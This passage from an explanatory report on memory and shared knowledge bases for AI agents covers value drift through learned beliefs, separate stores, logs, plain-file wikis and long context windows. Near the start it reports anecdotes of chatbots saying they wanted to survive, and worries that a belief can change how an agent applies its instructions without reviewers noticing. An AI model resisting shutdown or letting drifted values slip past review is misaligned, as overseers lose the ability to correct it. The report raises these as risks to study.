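3. It is hard to block this kind of learning without also blocking useful lessons, such as where to file a report.

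Herd compares this to a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. The child may have always cared about animals, but the new fact changed what caring about them required.

The essay's evidence is thin. It is mostly anecdotes, such as reports of chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and said they wanted to survive, and Herd acknowledges not having examined these reports closely. Herd thinks repeated reflection might also make an agent's values more stable, which could be good or bad depending on the values. Herd recommends studying the question directly by letting agents with memory form new beliefs in simulated text environments and observing what happens to their values.

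The argument applies to any lasting memory that an agent can write to, including a private log. With a shared knowledge base, a belief such as "some AI systems are people" could influence every task, but reviewers would have only one place to look for it. The rules discussed earlier can require a source and reject contradictions, but this belief might pass both checks. A reviewer would have to recognize that it changes how the agent applies its instructions.

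### Alternatives to a shared knowledge base

Separate stores are the most direct alternative. They can use a format suited to each kind of work, and they keep a lesson away from tasks where it might mislead. In the Illinois experiments, lessons kept separately for each kind of science task worked better than lessons the agent rewrote jointly. As a compromise, *cq exchange*, a later hosted version of Mozilla.ai's system, gives each user a private space alongside a public "Global Commons". FedAgentKE proposes another compromise, a federated system in which separate agent programs jointly develop lessons that transfer between them. Either approach could keep the billing project's formatting rules private while sharing the server's location.

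Another option is to preserve a complete log and derive everything else from it, as ActiveGraph does. This is compatible with a shared knowledge base, which could be one of the derived records. The designs differ in whether the agent trusts the log or the knowledge base when the two conflict. A log also takes little work to set up. In Agent KB, raw logs produced about half the gain of the structured records, without the step of writing those records.

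Some people would rather rely on plain files and a strong model. *How our shape of collaboration is evolving with LLMs* (xCO and Gurden, 2026) describes how the organization Dark Matter Labs first built a database with a web interface for its shared knowledge. The system was slow and produced false information, and staff showed little enthusiasm for it. They replaced it with a wiki that Claude Code maintains as files, with folders, rules and checks. The wiki is still a shared knowledge base, so this is evidence against a complicated database but not against sharing.

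The *MEME* results also favor plain files for dependent facts. But the strong model that maintained the file lost exact details, so it still helps to keep a log as well.

Longer context windows could make some of this work unnecessary. If the whole history fits in the context window, the agent doesn't have to extract facts, maintain pages or search for entries. The Olympia participants object that models miss relevant evidence in long prompts, but the study they cite dates from 2024. In the more recent SOMEM experiments, GPT-6 Luna answered questions about changed facts better with the full history than with the wiki.

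For a short project, reading the full history may therefore be the best choice. An agent that has worked for years may have a history too long for its context window. Even if the history fits, the agent has to process it again in every session and work out which parts apply. On MemTrapBench, Gemini scored about 24 points lower with the full history in its context window than with no history.
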